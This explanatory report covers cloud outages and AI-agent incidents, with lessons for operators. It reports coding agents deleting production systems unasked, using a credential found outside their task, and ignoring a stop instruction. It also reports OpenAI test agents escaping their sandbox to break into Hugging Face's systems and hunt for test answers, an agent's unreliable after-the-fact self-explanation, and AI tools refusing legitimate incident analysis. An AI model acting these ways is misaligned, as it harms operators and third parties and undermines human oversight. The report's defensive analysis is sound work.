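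Other automation had similar trouble. Redshift, a service for analysing large datasets, automatically replaces machines whose credentials have expired. It began replacements that could not finish because new virtual servers would not start, and AWS did not restore service to the last affected customers until 4:05 am on 21 October, more than 28 hours after the first failure. Lambda, which runs small programs on demand, lost machines to the failed health checks and could not replace them. Its engineers held back background jobs to prioritise requests that someone was waiting on.

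Constellation Research's *AWS delivers outage post mortem* (2025) concludes that automation both caused the outage and made recovery harder. The health checks are good evidence for the second claim, since they removed working machines when AWS was short of them. AWS is adding a "velocity control", which limits how much capacity a single load balancer can remove during a failover. This is the same kind of safeguard as a cap on the number of addresses an agent may block.

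### Cloudflare's oversized file

Cloudflare's bot detection scores every request by how likely it is to come from a program. The model that calculates the score reads a file listing the traits, or features, it uses. Software produces a new version of this file every five minutes and sends it to every machine in Cloudflare's network, because attackers change their methods quickly.

At 11:05 UTC on 18 November 2025, engineers changed the permissions in the database that supplies the file. The change let users see details of a second set of tables. The query that built the file looked up a table's columns by the table's name without specifying the database, so it now returned duplicates. As Prince explains, the file normally held about 60 features, and the software that handles customers' traffic had reserved memory for at most 200. The new file exceeded that limit, and the software failed when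 loading it.

The engineers were rolling out the permissions change gradually, but this did little to protect the network because each bad file went everywhere at once. The query produced a bad file whenever it ran on an updated part of the database. When it ran on a part that had not yet changed, a good file went out and the network recovered for a while. These temporary recoveries made the fault harder to diagnose, and the team first suspected an attack. A staged rollout therefore has to cover the data that a changed system produces as well as the change itself.

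Cloudflare was running two versions of its traffic software at the time. The newer one returned error pages. The older one kept working but gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers with rules against bots turned away many legitimate visitors. The rules worked as written, but the scores they relied on were wrong. This is one of the closest documented parallels to the online shop whose agent blocks its customers.

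Prince gives the start of the failures as 11:20 in his text and 11:28 in his timeline, while ThousandEyes (2025), a network monitoring company, measured them from about 11:30. At 13:05 engineers reduced the damage by making two important services bypass the newer software. By 13:37 they were confident that the file was the trigger. At 14:24 they stopped producing and distributing new versions of the file and tested an old one. By 14:30 the old file was in place and most traffic was flowing. The last services recovered at 17:06.

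Customers trying to repair their own sites ran into a second failure. Between 14:40 and 15:30, after Cloudflare had restored the good file, a backlog of logins overwhelmed the dashboard where customers change their settings, and people who retried added to the load. Cloudflare returned service to normal by adding capacity to the system behind the dashboard.

### A kill switch that caused an outage

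The outage of 5 December began with a security improvement. A serious vulnerability had been found in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites. To protect customers, Cloudflare engineers began raising the amount of each request that the company's web application firewall could examine, from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte. They made this change through a gradual rollout system (Cloudflare, 2025). An internal testing tool could not handle the larger size, so they turned the tool off through a different system, which sends settings to every server within seconds.

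The engineers used a kill switch for firewall rules. They had used it in earlier incidents and followed the written procedure this time too, but they had never applied it to a rule that calls another set of rules. The switch correctly skipped the rule. Because of a bug that had been in the code for years, a later step still tried to read the rule's result and failed when there was none.

The change went out at 08:47 UTC and had its full effect a minute later. Automated alerts led Cloudflare to declare an incident at 08:50, engineers reversed the change at 09:11, and all traffic was back at 09:12. The failure affected customers who used both the older traffic software and a standard set of firewall rules. These customers accounted for about 28 per cent of the web traffic Cloudflare handled.

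In *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025), a post on his blog Surfing Complexity, Hochstein strongly supports kill switches but points out that every reliability feature adds complexity and can create new ways to fail. This is a reason to test an agent's kill switch against every kind of action the agent can take, including one that it has half finished. For example, an agent might remove an old firewall rule before adding its replacement, and a switch that stops it in between would leave the firewall with neither rule.

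### What Cloudflare promised, and what it delivered

Two big outages within three weeks made Cloudflare look unreliable. In both, a harmful configuration change reached the whole network within seconds. That shared mechanism is stronger evidence of a common weakness than the timing of the outages. Hochstein warns against reading too much into such clusters. If 12 accidents a year happen independently and at random, the chance of exactly one in each month is 12!/12^12, or about 0.005 per cent, so nearly every year will have a month with more than one.

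Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), published on 19 December, set out a repair programme that took priority over all other work. (It gives the length of the November outage as about two hours and ten minutes, which does not fit Prince's timeline. From the first errors to the return of most traffic took about three hours.) Cloudflare promised to finish three things by the end of March 2026:

- It would roll out configuration changes in stages, as it already did with new software.
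- It would review how each system behaves when another system fails or sends it bad data.
- It would improve emergency access for its staff and remove circular dependencies, in which a repair tool needs the very system it is meant to repair.

Before Cloudflare releases new software, the team responsible decides which measurements show success or failure, how fast to proceed and what to do if something goes wrong. The software first handles employees' traffic, then that of a growing percentage of customers, starting with those on free plans. If a measurement gets worse at any stage, the system automatically returns to the previous version. Cloudflare had exempted configuration changes from this process because it valued their speed, but it has since conceded that it rarely needs to change the whole network almost instantly.

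The programme itself contributed to another outage on 20 February 2026. Some customers bring their own IP address ranges, which Cloudflare announces to other networks so that traffic can reach them. Staff had been removing unwanted ranges by hand, and engineers wanted to automate this risky work. Tuber and Trumic (2026) explain in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* that the automated task was supposed to request only the ranges marked for deletion, but it left the filter's value empty. The server returned every range, and the task began to delete them all.

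An engineer stopped the task after 50 minutes, when it had withdrawn about 1,100 of 4,306 ranges. At that rate it would have removed all of them in a little over three hours. About 800 ranges only needed a new announcement. The other 300 or so had also lost the settings that connected them to Cloudflare's products, and engineers had to restore these by hand and send them to every machine. They finished at 23:03 UTC, just over five hours after the first withdrawals. (Tuber and Trumic give the total as six hours and seven minutes, but their timeline runs from 17:56 to 23:03.)

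Cloudflare told customers that they could restore their ranges through the dashboard. But Laravel (2026), whose cloud service hosts web applications, found the option locked and had to wait for Cloudflare to repair its ranges.

Hochstein remarks in *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage* (Surfing Complexity, 2026) that work intended to improve reliability had again contributed to an incident. Cloudflare had tested what happens when a customer asks to remove a range, but not when a background task acts without any request. An operator could easily make the same mistake with an agent by testing it only on instructions from people.

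On 1 May 2026, Cloudflare reported that it had finished the programme in the preceding weeks, about a month later than planned. A new system called Snapstone now packages configuration changes and releases them in stages, with automatic rollback. If a file like November's appeared again, the software would reject it and keep using the last good version. Cloudflare had also given staff backup access to 18 key services. Previously, only a handful of people had emergency access to a few tools. More than 200 employees practised using the backup access on 7 April.

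On this account, Cloudflare carried out its main commitments, but the evidence comes from the company itself, which says only that "in most cases" internal configuration changes no longer take effect everywhere at once. The post does not mention the February outage. After that outage, Tuber and Trumic had promised a circuit breaker to stop address ranges from disappearing too quickly and snapshots for near-instant rollback. Cloudflare does not say in the post whether either is in use.

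The programme covers Cloudflare's own changes, not those its customers make. When Cloudflare announced its plan, a customer's new firewall rule could still reach most of the network within seconds, and the May post announces no change to that. If the shop's agent mistakenly uses Cloudflare to block a mobile gateway, the shop therefore cannot count on Snapstone to catch the mistake and needs its own staged rollout.

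A small company will find staged rollouts harder than Cloudflare does, because it has less traffic in which to notice a problem. Suppose an online shop normally gets 10,000 logins an hour and a mistaken block affects 5 per cent of its customers. If the first stage covers 1 per cent of traffic, the shop expects 100 logins an hour there and loses five of them. Random variation is about ten logins either way, so nobody would notice the loss. At 25 per cent of traffic, the shop would lose 125 of 2,500 logins, against a normal variation of about 50. The shop therefore needs a larger or longer first stage, and a longer stage gives a real attacker more time.

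### Responding to an agent that is doing harm

Responders should usually stop the automation before they repair its effects. If Cloudflare had replaced the oversized file but kept generating new versions, the next one could have overwritten the good file within five minutes. Similarly, if the shop unblocks its customers while the agent is still running, the agent may block them again. The order matters more for an agent than for a fixed program, because an agent might mistake the sudden removal of hundreds of blocks for an intruder's work and try to reverse it.

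A team can stop the automation without losing its protection. In November, Cloudflare restored an earlier version of the bot file, which kept detection running on slightly old information. The shop could likewise restore yesterday's deny list. It would lose any correct blocks added today, but it would still block known attackers.

How long the repair takes depends heavily on what the automation has changed or interrupted. In this table, the times run from the first failures:

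| Outage | Time until engineers stopped or corrected the original fault | Time until full recovery |
|---|---|---|
| AWS, October 2025 | 2 h 37 min | 14 h 32 min, longer for some Redshift customers |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | about 3 h | 5 h 38 min |
| Cloudflare, December 2025 | 24 min | 25 min |
| Cloudflare, February 2026 | 50 min | 5 h 7 min |

The December outage ended almost as soon as engineers reversed the change, because they only had to restore one setting. In the February outage, they had to rebuild deleted data. If an agent can only add entries to a deny list, its changes are easy to reverse as long as each entry records who made it and when. If it can also delete or rewrite rules, engineers need a saved copy of the firewall's configuration from before each change.

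Responders also have to plan for the return of normal traffic. In the earlier example of a wrongly blocked range with 256,000 people behind it, many of their phones may keep retrying throughout the outage. If everyone returns at once and the login system can handle 200 people a second, admitting them all will take at least 21 minutes, and longer with repeated attempts. The shop could unblock the range in stages or show customers a waiting page. Unblocking in stages keeps legitimate customers out for longer, so it makes sense only if the login system cannot take the load.

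The agent could mistake this rush for an attack, as with customers' retries during the block. So the shop should leave the agent in read-only mode until traffic has settled, just as AWS waited for EC2 to recover before switching automatic failover back on.

Emergency tools must work when the system they repair is down. Other AWS teams store locks like the Enactors' in DynamoDB, but the DynamoDB team kept its locks in DNS because it might need the Enactors to recover from a DynamoDB failure. Even so, AWS had to repair key internal tools during the outage before recovery could proceed. Many customers could not log in to the AWS console, in some cases even with the account's master credential, and nobody could open a support case for nearly three hours. According to Akamai, which competes with AWS, customers' written procedures for switching to backup systems assumed access to AWS interfaces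 that were unavailable.

Cloudflare's outages have repeatedly blocked access to the tools people needed to respond to them. In the February 2025 storage outage, the tool for turning the storage service back on depended on that service. In November, customers could not log in to the dashboard because the login page used Turnstile, Cloudflare's test for telling people from bots, which had also failed. Cloudflare says its access controls also kept staff from the tools they needed in both late-2025 outages.

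Blocks set through a control panel may stay in force when the panel fails. On 26 November 2026, Cloudflare warned that requests to its dashboard and related interfaces might fail, but that security features in its network were unaffected (outages.live, *Cloudflare Dashboard and Cloudflare API service issues*, 2026). A shop that discovered a wrong block at that moment might have been unable to remove it. An expiry time on each block helps, provided that the part of the network enforcing the block also applies the expiry. The shop should also have a second way to direct traffic to its servers, and staff should test it from outside the office in case the agent has blocked the office's address.

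### Why fixed rules are easier to repair

The programs in these outages followed fixed rules, so engineers could reproduce their faults. Cloudflare's query returns duplicates every time it runs with the new permissions, and the December kill switch triggers the same error whenever someone applies it to that kind of rule. The AWS race is harder to reproduce because it needs unusual timing, but engineers can force the steps into the same order in a test, and the endpoint will lose its addresses. After a correction, they can repeat the test to confirm that the endpoint keeps them.

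An agent's mistake, by contrast, may not recur even with the same traffic. If the shop rewrites the agent's instructions after a wrong block and replays the traffic 100 times without an error, it can be 95 per cent confident only that the error rate for this case is below about 3 per cent.

In SiliconANGLE's *When well-behaved agents trigger disaster* (2026), Cisco executive Joe Vaccaro argues that the AWS and Cloudflare failures arose from interactions between systems that each worked correctly, and that agents will make such failures more common because they use judgement instead of following set rules. In his invented example, one agent adds database capacity, a second removes what looks like waste, and a third sends more traffic to the same database, which fails within two minutes. An agent also cannot reliably tell whether another agent's action was deliberate or a mistake, so the two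 may keep undoing each other's work.

The example is plausible, but Vaccaro overstates how well the parts worked in 2025. AWS itself describes a latent defect in its DNS automation, and Cloudflare found errors in the code behind both of its outages. Engineers could identify and correct those defects. If Vaccaro is right about agents, responders may sometimes find no defect in any single agent and will have to limit what the agents are allowed to do. Those limits can be fixed rules, which engineers can test the same way as AWS's corrected Enactor.

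## Two deletions of live systems by coding agents

In December 2025 and April 2026, coding agents (AI agents that write software and change the systems it runs on) deleted live systems that customers were using. According to published accounts, the agents chose deletion as a way to carry out another task and had credentials that allowed it, whereas the programs behind the cloud outages of late 2025 followed fixed rules. The companies involved disagreed about how much the agent was to blame, and an operator's choice of safeguards depends partly on the answer.

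### Kiro and AWS Cost Explorer

In December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on AWS, failed in one AWS region in mainland China. The Financial Times reported in February 2026, citing people familiar with the matter, that the interruption lasted 13 hours. According to Reuters' summary of that report, engineers had allowed Amazon's coding agent Kiro to make certain changes, and Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Last Week in AWS, a newsletter about the company, adds that Kiro did this through CloudFormation, AWS's tool for building a set of cloud resources from a template. Deleting and rebuilding is a normal way to repair a test system that nobody depends on, but in production it leaves customers without service until the replacement works.

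In a rebuttal that GeekWire called unusually pointed, Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The fault lay in a role (a set of permissions that a person or program takes on for a task), and Amazon argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual work. The event affected one service in one of 39 regions, and no customer contacted the company about it. Amazon called the interruption brief but did not give its length, and it did not explicitly deny that Kiro had made the change.

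The Financial Times had also reported a second AI-related outage that December. Amazon called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". But in March, the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* reported Amazon's position that the second incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service". Both statements could be true if an internal system broke.

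### Whether the role or the agent was at fault

The case for Amazon's explanation is that an engineer's mistake or a faulty script could have deleted the same environment with the same permissions, so Kiro's use of AI was incidental. With a correct role, AWS's access system would have blocked the deletion even if Kiro had attempted it. PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool* also quotes an AWS spokesperson as saying that Kiro requests authorisation before any action by default and that users configure what it may do. This suggests that somebody either approved the change or had turned off the authorisation requests.

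The case for blaming the agent starts with its decision to use the permission. Companies often give engineers broader access than each task needs, partly because an engineer fixing a small fault in a live service rarely begins by deleting the service. An agent might delete it if rebuilding from scratch looks like the most reliable way to finish the task. A role that caused no trouble for years can therefore become dangerous when an agent starts using it, even though nobody has changed its permissions.

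Both explanations can be right, because the deletion required both Kiro's choice and permissions broad enough to carry it out. But they lead to different repairs. If the problem was the role, AWS should correct it and look for others like it. Agents could then still use every permission that engineers legitimately hold, which for some engineers includes replacing production environments. If the problem was the agent's choice, agents need narrower permissions than the engineers they work for, and a person has to approve their deletions in production.

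Amazon says it added numerous safeguards but names only one, mandatory peer review for production access. This goes further than correcting a role's permissions, because a second person can catch a bad decision by an agent or an engineer. Amazon doesn't say whether peers review each change or only who gets access. Reviewing each change would let them refuse a deletion, but if they review only access, an agent that already has it can still delete the environment.

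### More incidents at Amazon in 2026

The dispute resumed in March 2026 over Amazon's online shop. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites Financial Times reporting that the retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week. Ars Technica (2026), in *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off ...*, quotes an internal briefing note about a "trend of incidents" whose characteristics included a "high blast radius" and "Gen-AI assisted changes". The note listed new uses of generative AI, for which safeguards were not yet fully established, as a contributing factor.

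Amazon answered that only one of the recent incidents had involved AI tools. It said the cause in that case was unrelated to AI, and that its systems had let an engineering team's mistake spread further than it should have. It also described the staff meeting about the outages as a routine weekly review, and said that the Financial Times had corrected some of its first claims. Job cuts are a competing explanation. Engineers told the newspaper that the cuts had left their teams with more urgent incidents each day, which Amazon disputes.

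According to Roytburg's headline, the website's troubles came from "inaccurate advice" that an AI agent had taken from an old wiki. If that is right, read-only mode would not have prevented the failure, because a person who follows a read-only agent's advice can still cause an outage. A reviewer would have to check the source of the advice as well as the change.

Requiring senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes would treat AI as a separate risk, whereas the peer review Amazon announced in February applies to everyone. If Ars Technica's report of the requirement is accurate, Amazon rejected its critics' explanation but adopted the remedy that fits it. The public evidence does not settle how much AI contributed to these outages. The internal note is better evidence than an outsider's guess, but it lists several factors and does not show how much each mattered.

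### How PocketOS lost its database

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle records. It ran on Railway, a company that hosts applications and databases. On Friday, 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted its production database. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The fullest account comes from PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*:

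1. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system for rehearsing changes, when it found that two credentials did not match.
2. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, which is a virtual disk on Railway. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It searched for a token that would let it do so and found one in a file unrelated to the task.
4. It sent Railway's programming interface (API) a single request to delete the volume.
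5. Railway's system accepted the token and deleted the volume at once, without asking for confirmation. The volume held the production database, and the backups stored with it disappeared too.

Crane says this took nine seconds. He had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know it could also delete a production database. The most recent backup he could reach was three months old.

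PocketOS restored that old copy, so its customers could work again, but with three months of data missing. When people arrived to collect rental cars on Saturday morning, the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Customers who had signed up during the missing months were no longer in the database, although the payment system was still billing them.

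### What Railway recovered

When Crane published his account, more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway had not told him whether it could recover the data. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Railway restored the data on Sunday, 30 minutes after its chief executive, Jake Cooper, connected with Crane. The disruption had lasted about two days. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writes for Railway that the customer is back "with all their data", and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete. Crane also confirmed the recovery, but in the posts these outlets quote, he does not say whether anything was missing.

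Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site in case a data centre fails, whether or not the customer has set up backups. Abdelwahab explains that the agent's request had also marked the customer's ordinary backups as deleted, so they looked unavailable in the control panel. Crane's conclusion was reasonable given what he could see, but it was wrong. Early reports that the backups were gone for good are out of date.

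If the restoration took half an hour, most of the two days went to finding someone who knew it was possible. Crane had publicly alerted Cooper within ten minutes of discovering the loss. Before an incident, an operator should find out whom to call at its hosting company and what that company can restore. For this reason, Crane wants providers to publish recovery times.

Because the recovery came late, staff would also have had to merge the weekend's new bookings with the old records. The recovered database would have ended on Friday afternoon, and the three-month-old copy had been in use since then. When a team puts an emergency copy into service, it should note the time and keep everything entered afterwards easy to identify.

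Other customers can't count on the same rescue. In May 2026, docrocket-mad asked for it in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, after a command inside the database had erased its tables. The reply pinned as the solution explained that Railway's safeguards cover the deletion of a volume, but here the volume was intact and the database had carried out a valid command. The customer had saved the database's files before restarting anything and was trying to rebuild the data from the write-ahead log, where the database records each change. Restarting or cleaning up first might have made rebuilding impossible.

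### Containment within nine seconds

The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, too little time for a person to stop it. In Cloudflare's storage outage of February 2025, critical alerts fired five minutes after the employee's mistake, and an agent that fast could have made 33 such deletions in a row by then. Even if an alert fired instantly, someone would still have to read it, understand it and reach the kill switch. Measures to limit the harm therefore have to be in place before the agent acts.

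A kill switch is still necessary because, as Abdelwahab and Hochstein both warn, an agent may keep going after a mistake. Telling the agent to stop is a poor substitute. Crane cites a December 2025 case in which a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and Cursor's agent acknowledged the instruction, then ran more commands.

Operators also need to know which actions can't be undone, which depends on the system as much as on the command. Railway kept a volume's data for 48 hours if someone deleted it through the control panel, but deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026) describes an API deletion eleven days before the PocketOS incident. A Railway customer meant to remove one of two conflicting volumes and picked the one with the production data. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was permanent. The customer called it their own mistake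 and mentioned no agent, which supports the kind of argument Amazon made about Kiro. The reply also shows that Railway staff knew about the gap between the control panel and the API before an agent deleted a volume that way.

### Delayed deletion

Railway fixed this for volumes within a week. Its *Changelog #0288* (2026), published on 1 May, announced that volumes deleted through the API would also remain recoverable for 48 hours. With this kind of deletion, called a soft delete, the system marks the data as deleted but erases it only when a timer runs out, and someone can cancel the deletion until then. A soft delete protects the data, but the service may still stop as soon as the database loses its disk.

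A 48-hour window for restoring a volume helps only if someone learns of the deletion in time. The agent at PocketOS acted on a Friday afternoon, so the window would have closed on Sunday afternoon, before a company that takes weekends off was back at work. For deletions in the control panel, Railway emails a link for restoring the volume, and an operator should make sure that such emails reach whoever is on call.

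The agent must not be able to shorten the delay or empty the bin. According to an automated support reply in *Detached volume cannot be deleted* (2026), nobody, including Railway's staff, could shorten Railway's window in August 2026. The customer had tried several ways to delete a volume because it kept appearing after each apparent success. An agent could react the same way and look for a more drastic method, so the system should show plainly that the deletion is already pending.

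It is unclear how widely Railway applies the delay. Abdelwahab wrote that "all deletes" now had it. But *Accidentally deleted production project + Postgres* (whoszsubham, 2026) describes the loss of a whole project through Railway's command-line tool on 18 June, after which support replied that such deletions were still immediate and permanent. The change may have covered single volumes but not projects, or the reply may have been out of date. An operator can find out by deleting disposable test projects through every route an agent could use.

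The online shop can apply the same idea to its firewall. When the agent sends a request to delete a rule, the program that handles it can disable the rule instead, and a separate scheduler can erase disabled rules after a week. If the deletion was a mistake, an engineer only has to switch the rule back on.

### Backups the agent cannot reach

Crane objects that Railway stored its volume backups with the volume they were meant to protect, so one request removed both. Railway still warned of this months later, in Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres*, a guide for users of the database program Postgres. The guide describes three kinds of backup, which protect against different losses. This table adds delayed deletion for comparison:

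| Protection | Someone deletes the volume | Someone erases tables inside the database | The hosting account is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed deletion | Recoverable until the timer ends | No help | No help |
| Snapshots of the volume | Lost with the volume | Recoverable as of the last snapshot | Lost |
| Point-in-time recovery, which replays the log of changes | Lost, according to the guide | Recoverable to just before the mistake | Lost |
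| Exported copy kept with another company | Recoverable as of the last export | Recoverable as of the last export | Recoverable as of the last export |

With a nightly export, PocketOS would have lost at most a day of bookings instead of facing a gap of three months. The guide suggests using a scheduled job to upload the export to a storage bucket, either on Railway or elsewhere. A token like the one the agent found could probably reach a bucket in the same Railway account, since that token carried all of its owner's permissions. Wherever the copy is stored, access to it should require separate credentials that never appear on a machine where the agent works. The backup job's own key should let it add files but not delete or overwrite them.

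Storing keys with the hosting company adds another risk. Datta (2026) reports in *Railway's security incident* that on 21 October 2026 Railway disclosed an intrusion into the systems that store its customers' settings, which often include database passwords and cloud credentials. If those settings include the backup key and that key can delete files, an intruder could destroy both the database and its backup.

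A backup with a second provider also helps when the first provider makes the mistake. Google Cloud deleted an Australian investment fund's systems in 2024, and copies in another region did not help. A backup with a different company saved the data, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* (2024). Replication is meant to keep copies identical, so it can also replicate a deletion.

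Railway's guide advises customers to practise restoring an export into a scratch database and to record how long this takes and how old the data is. Railway also warns that restoring a volume snapshot removes all newer snapshots. Someone in a hurry who picks the wrong date may lose the better copies. Point-in-time recovery is safer while the team is still working out what happened, because it creates a second database and leaves the original unchanged.

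### Narrow tokens

Crane complains that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning it can do everything. Abdelwahab disputes this. Railway offers tokens for a whole account, one workspace or one project, and PocketOS had the broadest kind. He concedes that the token creation process did not make the choice obvious and tended to give more access than the work needed.

Both are partly right. Railway's *Public API* explains that a project token works only in one environment of one project. If the agent had found a project token for staging, Railway would have refused its request to delete a production volume. But Railway describes no way to limit these tokens by type of operation. A token for managing production web domains would therefore have to be a production token, which could presumably delete the production database too. The tokens Crane requested, which would permit only certain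 operations, would close this gap.

A token that covers only the shop's production firewall keeps the agent away from the customer database, but the agent can still erase all the firewall rules if the token allows every operation. The token should therefore cover only entries on the deny list.

Narrow permissions also fail if the agent can find broader credentials. The agent at PocketOS searched for and used a credential that nobody had given it for the task. An operator should therefore search the agent's machine for every credential it could read, including those in old configuration files, and treat everything they allow as part of the agent's permissions.

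### Confirmation outside the agent

Crane's other main demand is that destructive operations require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself. He suggests typing the volume's name, or approval by text message or email. Typing the name would not stop an agent, because it can include the name in its request. Approval by email works only if the agent cannot read the mailbox. The approver also needs to see what the request will destroy, including the environment, the amount of data and the services that use it, because a busy person may well approve a message that contains only "delete volume 3d2c42fb".

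Like the shop's limits on IP blocks, this check belongs in the system that carries out the request. Prisma, which makes database software, has built a version of this check into its tool, on the principle that an agent needs a person's explicit confirmation before it empties a database. It exempts temporary databases created for the task at hand, which spares people many unnecessary questions. Prisma's check would not have helped PocketOS, because the agent sent its request directly to Railway's API instead of going through such a tool.

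Railway's safeguards have the same weakness. The company recommends that agents connect through a server that offers a fixed set of tools and uses short-lived tokens, and Abdelwahab claims that an agent there cannot "go rogue". That holds at most for actions that go through the server, because an agent that finds a token on disk can still send requests directly to the API. Only a check in the API covers both routes, as delayed deletion now does for volumes.

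### The agent's "confession"

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the data. The reply began with a rule against guessing, which included an expletive, and continued "and that's exactly what I did". The agent said it had assumed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked this or read Railway's documentation, and had violated every principle it was given. Crane presents the reply as a written confession and as proof that the explanation of the failure is not his own speculation. Futurism noted that his account relies heavily on this self-diagnosis and is therefore not wholly reliable.

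A language model produces such a reply like any other text, by continuing the conversation. That conversation would normally contain the agent's instructions, a record of its commands, and a question from someone who has just lost his data, so an apologetic list of broken rules is a likely continuation. The model may have no access to the computation that produced the earlier command, and its reply may therefore be a plausible reconstruction of a motive rather than a report of one. If Crane had asked which of Railway's defaults had caused the deletion, the model might have blamed Railway just as fluently.

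The wording of the agent's confession is another reason not to take it at face value. The rule it quotes forbids destructive "git commands" unless the user asks for them. Git is a program that tracks versions of code, and deleting a disk through a hosting company's API is not a git command. The agent applied the rule anyway, arguing that the deletion was far worse. The confession suggests that the agent broke a clear prohibition, but this particular rule may never have covered the action. If so, the operator would need to fix its instructions as well as its permissions.

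Investigators can still use the reply as a list of leads. They can check the instructions to see which rules existed and the command log to see whether the agent opened Railway's documentation, but they cannot confirm from these records that it "guessed". Reasoning that the agent wrote before sending the command is better evidence because the outcome could not have influenced it, though it may still omit what actually determined the choice.

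The operator can learn more from an experiment, by rebuilding the situation in an isolated copy with a harmless token, running the agent many times and changing one condition at a time. Suppose the agent deletes the volume in 12 of 100 runs under the original rule, and in 11 of 100 under a rule that explicitly forbids deletion through an API. Then the wording of the rule makes little difference, even if the agent's confession emphasizes it. If the deletions stop when the token is missing from the unrelated file, removing stray tokens is an effective fix, whatever happened inside the model.

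Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab explains how an agent working in PocketOS's staging environment came to use the identifier of a production volume. Staging and production may have shared a volume, in which case PocketOS needed to separate them. Or the agent may have obtained a list of all volumes and chosen the wrong one, which a token limited to staging would have prevented. In its confession, the agent mentioned only that it had not checked whether the identifier was shared. The log of the agent's requests to Railway should show which explanation is correct.

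## OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face and other intrusions found late

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. When PocketOS lost its database, it was both the victim and the agent's operator, so it could stop the agent and read its records. In the Hugging Face intrusion, the victim and the operator were different companies. Hugging Face could see the intrusion but did not know whose agents were behind it, and OpenAI, which could have stopped the agents, did not know about the intrusion.

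The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit software flaws, and OpenAI had turned off some of their safeguards to measure their full ability. They left OpenAI's isolated test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems to look for the test's answers. According to OpenAI's technical report, most of the activity came from a research model that the company never planned to release. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part.

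| Date (2026) | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | | Responders trace an alert to the test and let it continue |
| 4–7 July | | The agents bring down an internal service; OpenAI repairs it and resumes testing |
| 11–13 July | Agents are inside production systems until the company cuts their access | Does not yet know of the intrusion |
| 16 July | Discloses the intrusion, source unknown | |
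| 17 July | | Asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its data is affected |
| 19 July | | An alert leads to an investigation, and OpenAI begins stopping the test |
| 20 July | Confirms that credentials found by OpenAI match its own case | Concludes that its agents were the likely source and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | | Publicly discloses its role |
| 23–29 July | | Shuts down the research model and its relatives |
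| 26 August | | Publishes its technical report |

### Alerts that paged nobody

Hugging Face detected the agents without outside help. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company uses a language model to separate real security signals from everyday noise, and that several signals together exposed the intrusion. But according to SANS, which drew on a debrief the company gave to security leaders, the alerts had the wrong severity and arrived over a weekend, so nobody on call was paged. *Every credential was a read*, a blog post by the security vendor Delinea, also says that the detection system correlated the attack correctly but failed to escalate it. According to Dubach, the agents entered production on Saturday 11 July and their access ended on Monday 13 July.

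Part of the problem was that no single event looked serious. Rob T. Lee, writing for SANS, says the agents' early exploration appeared as low-confidence probes, each below the threshold for escalation. The shop's agent could likewise cause an outage through a series of blocks that each look routine. An alert should therefore also trigger on the total number of blocks or a fall in successful logins.

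Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a high-severity signal pages someone within minutes on any day. This helps only if the system detects when many minor signals add up to a severe one. The company's team also said it should have planted decoy credentials, which no legitimate program would use. An agent that tries every credential it finds will probably use a decoy early and trigger an alert.

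### Containing an unknown agent

Hugging Face was able to act without knowing the source of the intrusion. It closed the weaknesses that had let the agents in, revoked the affected credentials and rebuilt the compromised machines. Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face*, a reprint of an article in The Register, reports that the company rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies. The agents had scattered code from hacking exercises across the systems, and responders struggled to distinguish it from real rootkits (software that hides an intruder's presence), so they rebuilt when in doubt.

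That figure comes from *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), a Cloud Security Alliance brief for security leaders that Lee co-wrote with input from Hugging Face's response team. Lee concludes that rebuilding from known-good copies is better than reconstructing an attack path that may be partly fictitious. The shop would have less reason to rebuild machines after a mistaken IP block, because nobody would have planted software on them.

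The responders could tell early that they faced an autonomous agent. It repeated steps that had already worked, followed sophisticated attacks with pointless commands and left thousands of lines of incoherent text in the logs. These signs did not show that the operator was OpenAI, which was running its own models with reduced safeguards. On 16 July, Hugging Face suggested that the agent might be either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an openly available model without restrictions. Responders who assume that an agent's operator is hostile may not think to ask a familiar supplier about its tests.

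### AI tools that refused to help

The responders had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, so they turned to leading commercial AI models. Their requests had to include real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked them because the safeguards could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. Hugging Face did not name the providers or say how much time it lost.

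It then ran the analysis on its own hardware with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's involvement. Using its own hardware also kept the attack data, including stolen credentials, inside the company. Hugging Face says its AI agents did in hours what would usually take days. SANS's *Stop Freaking Out and Start Fixing Things*, a summary of a panel discussion, gives a smaller speedup, from three or four days to about one.

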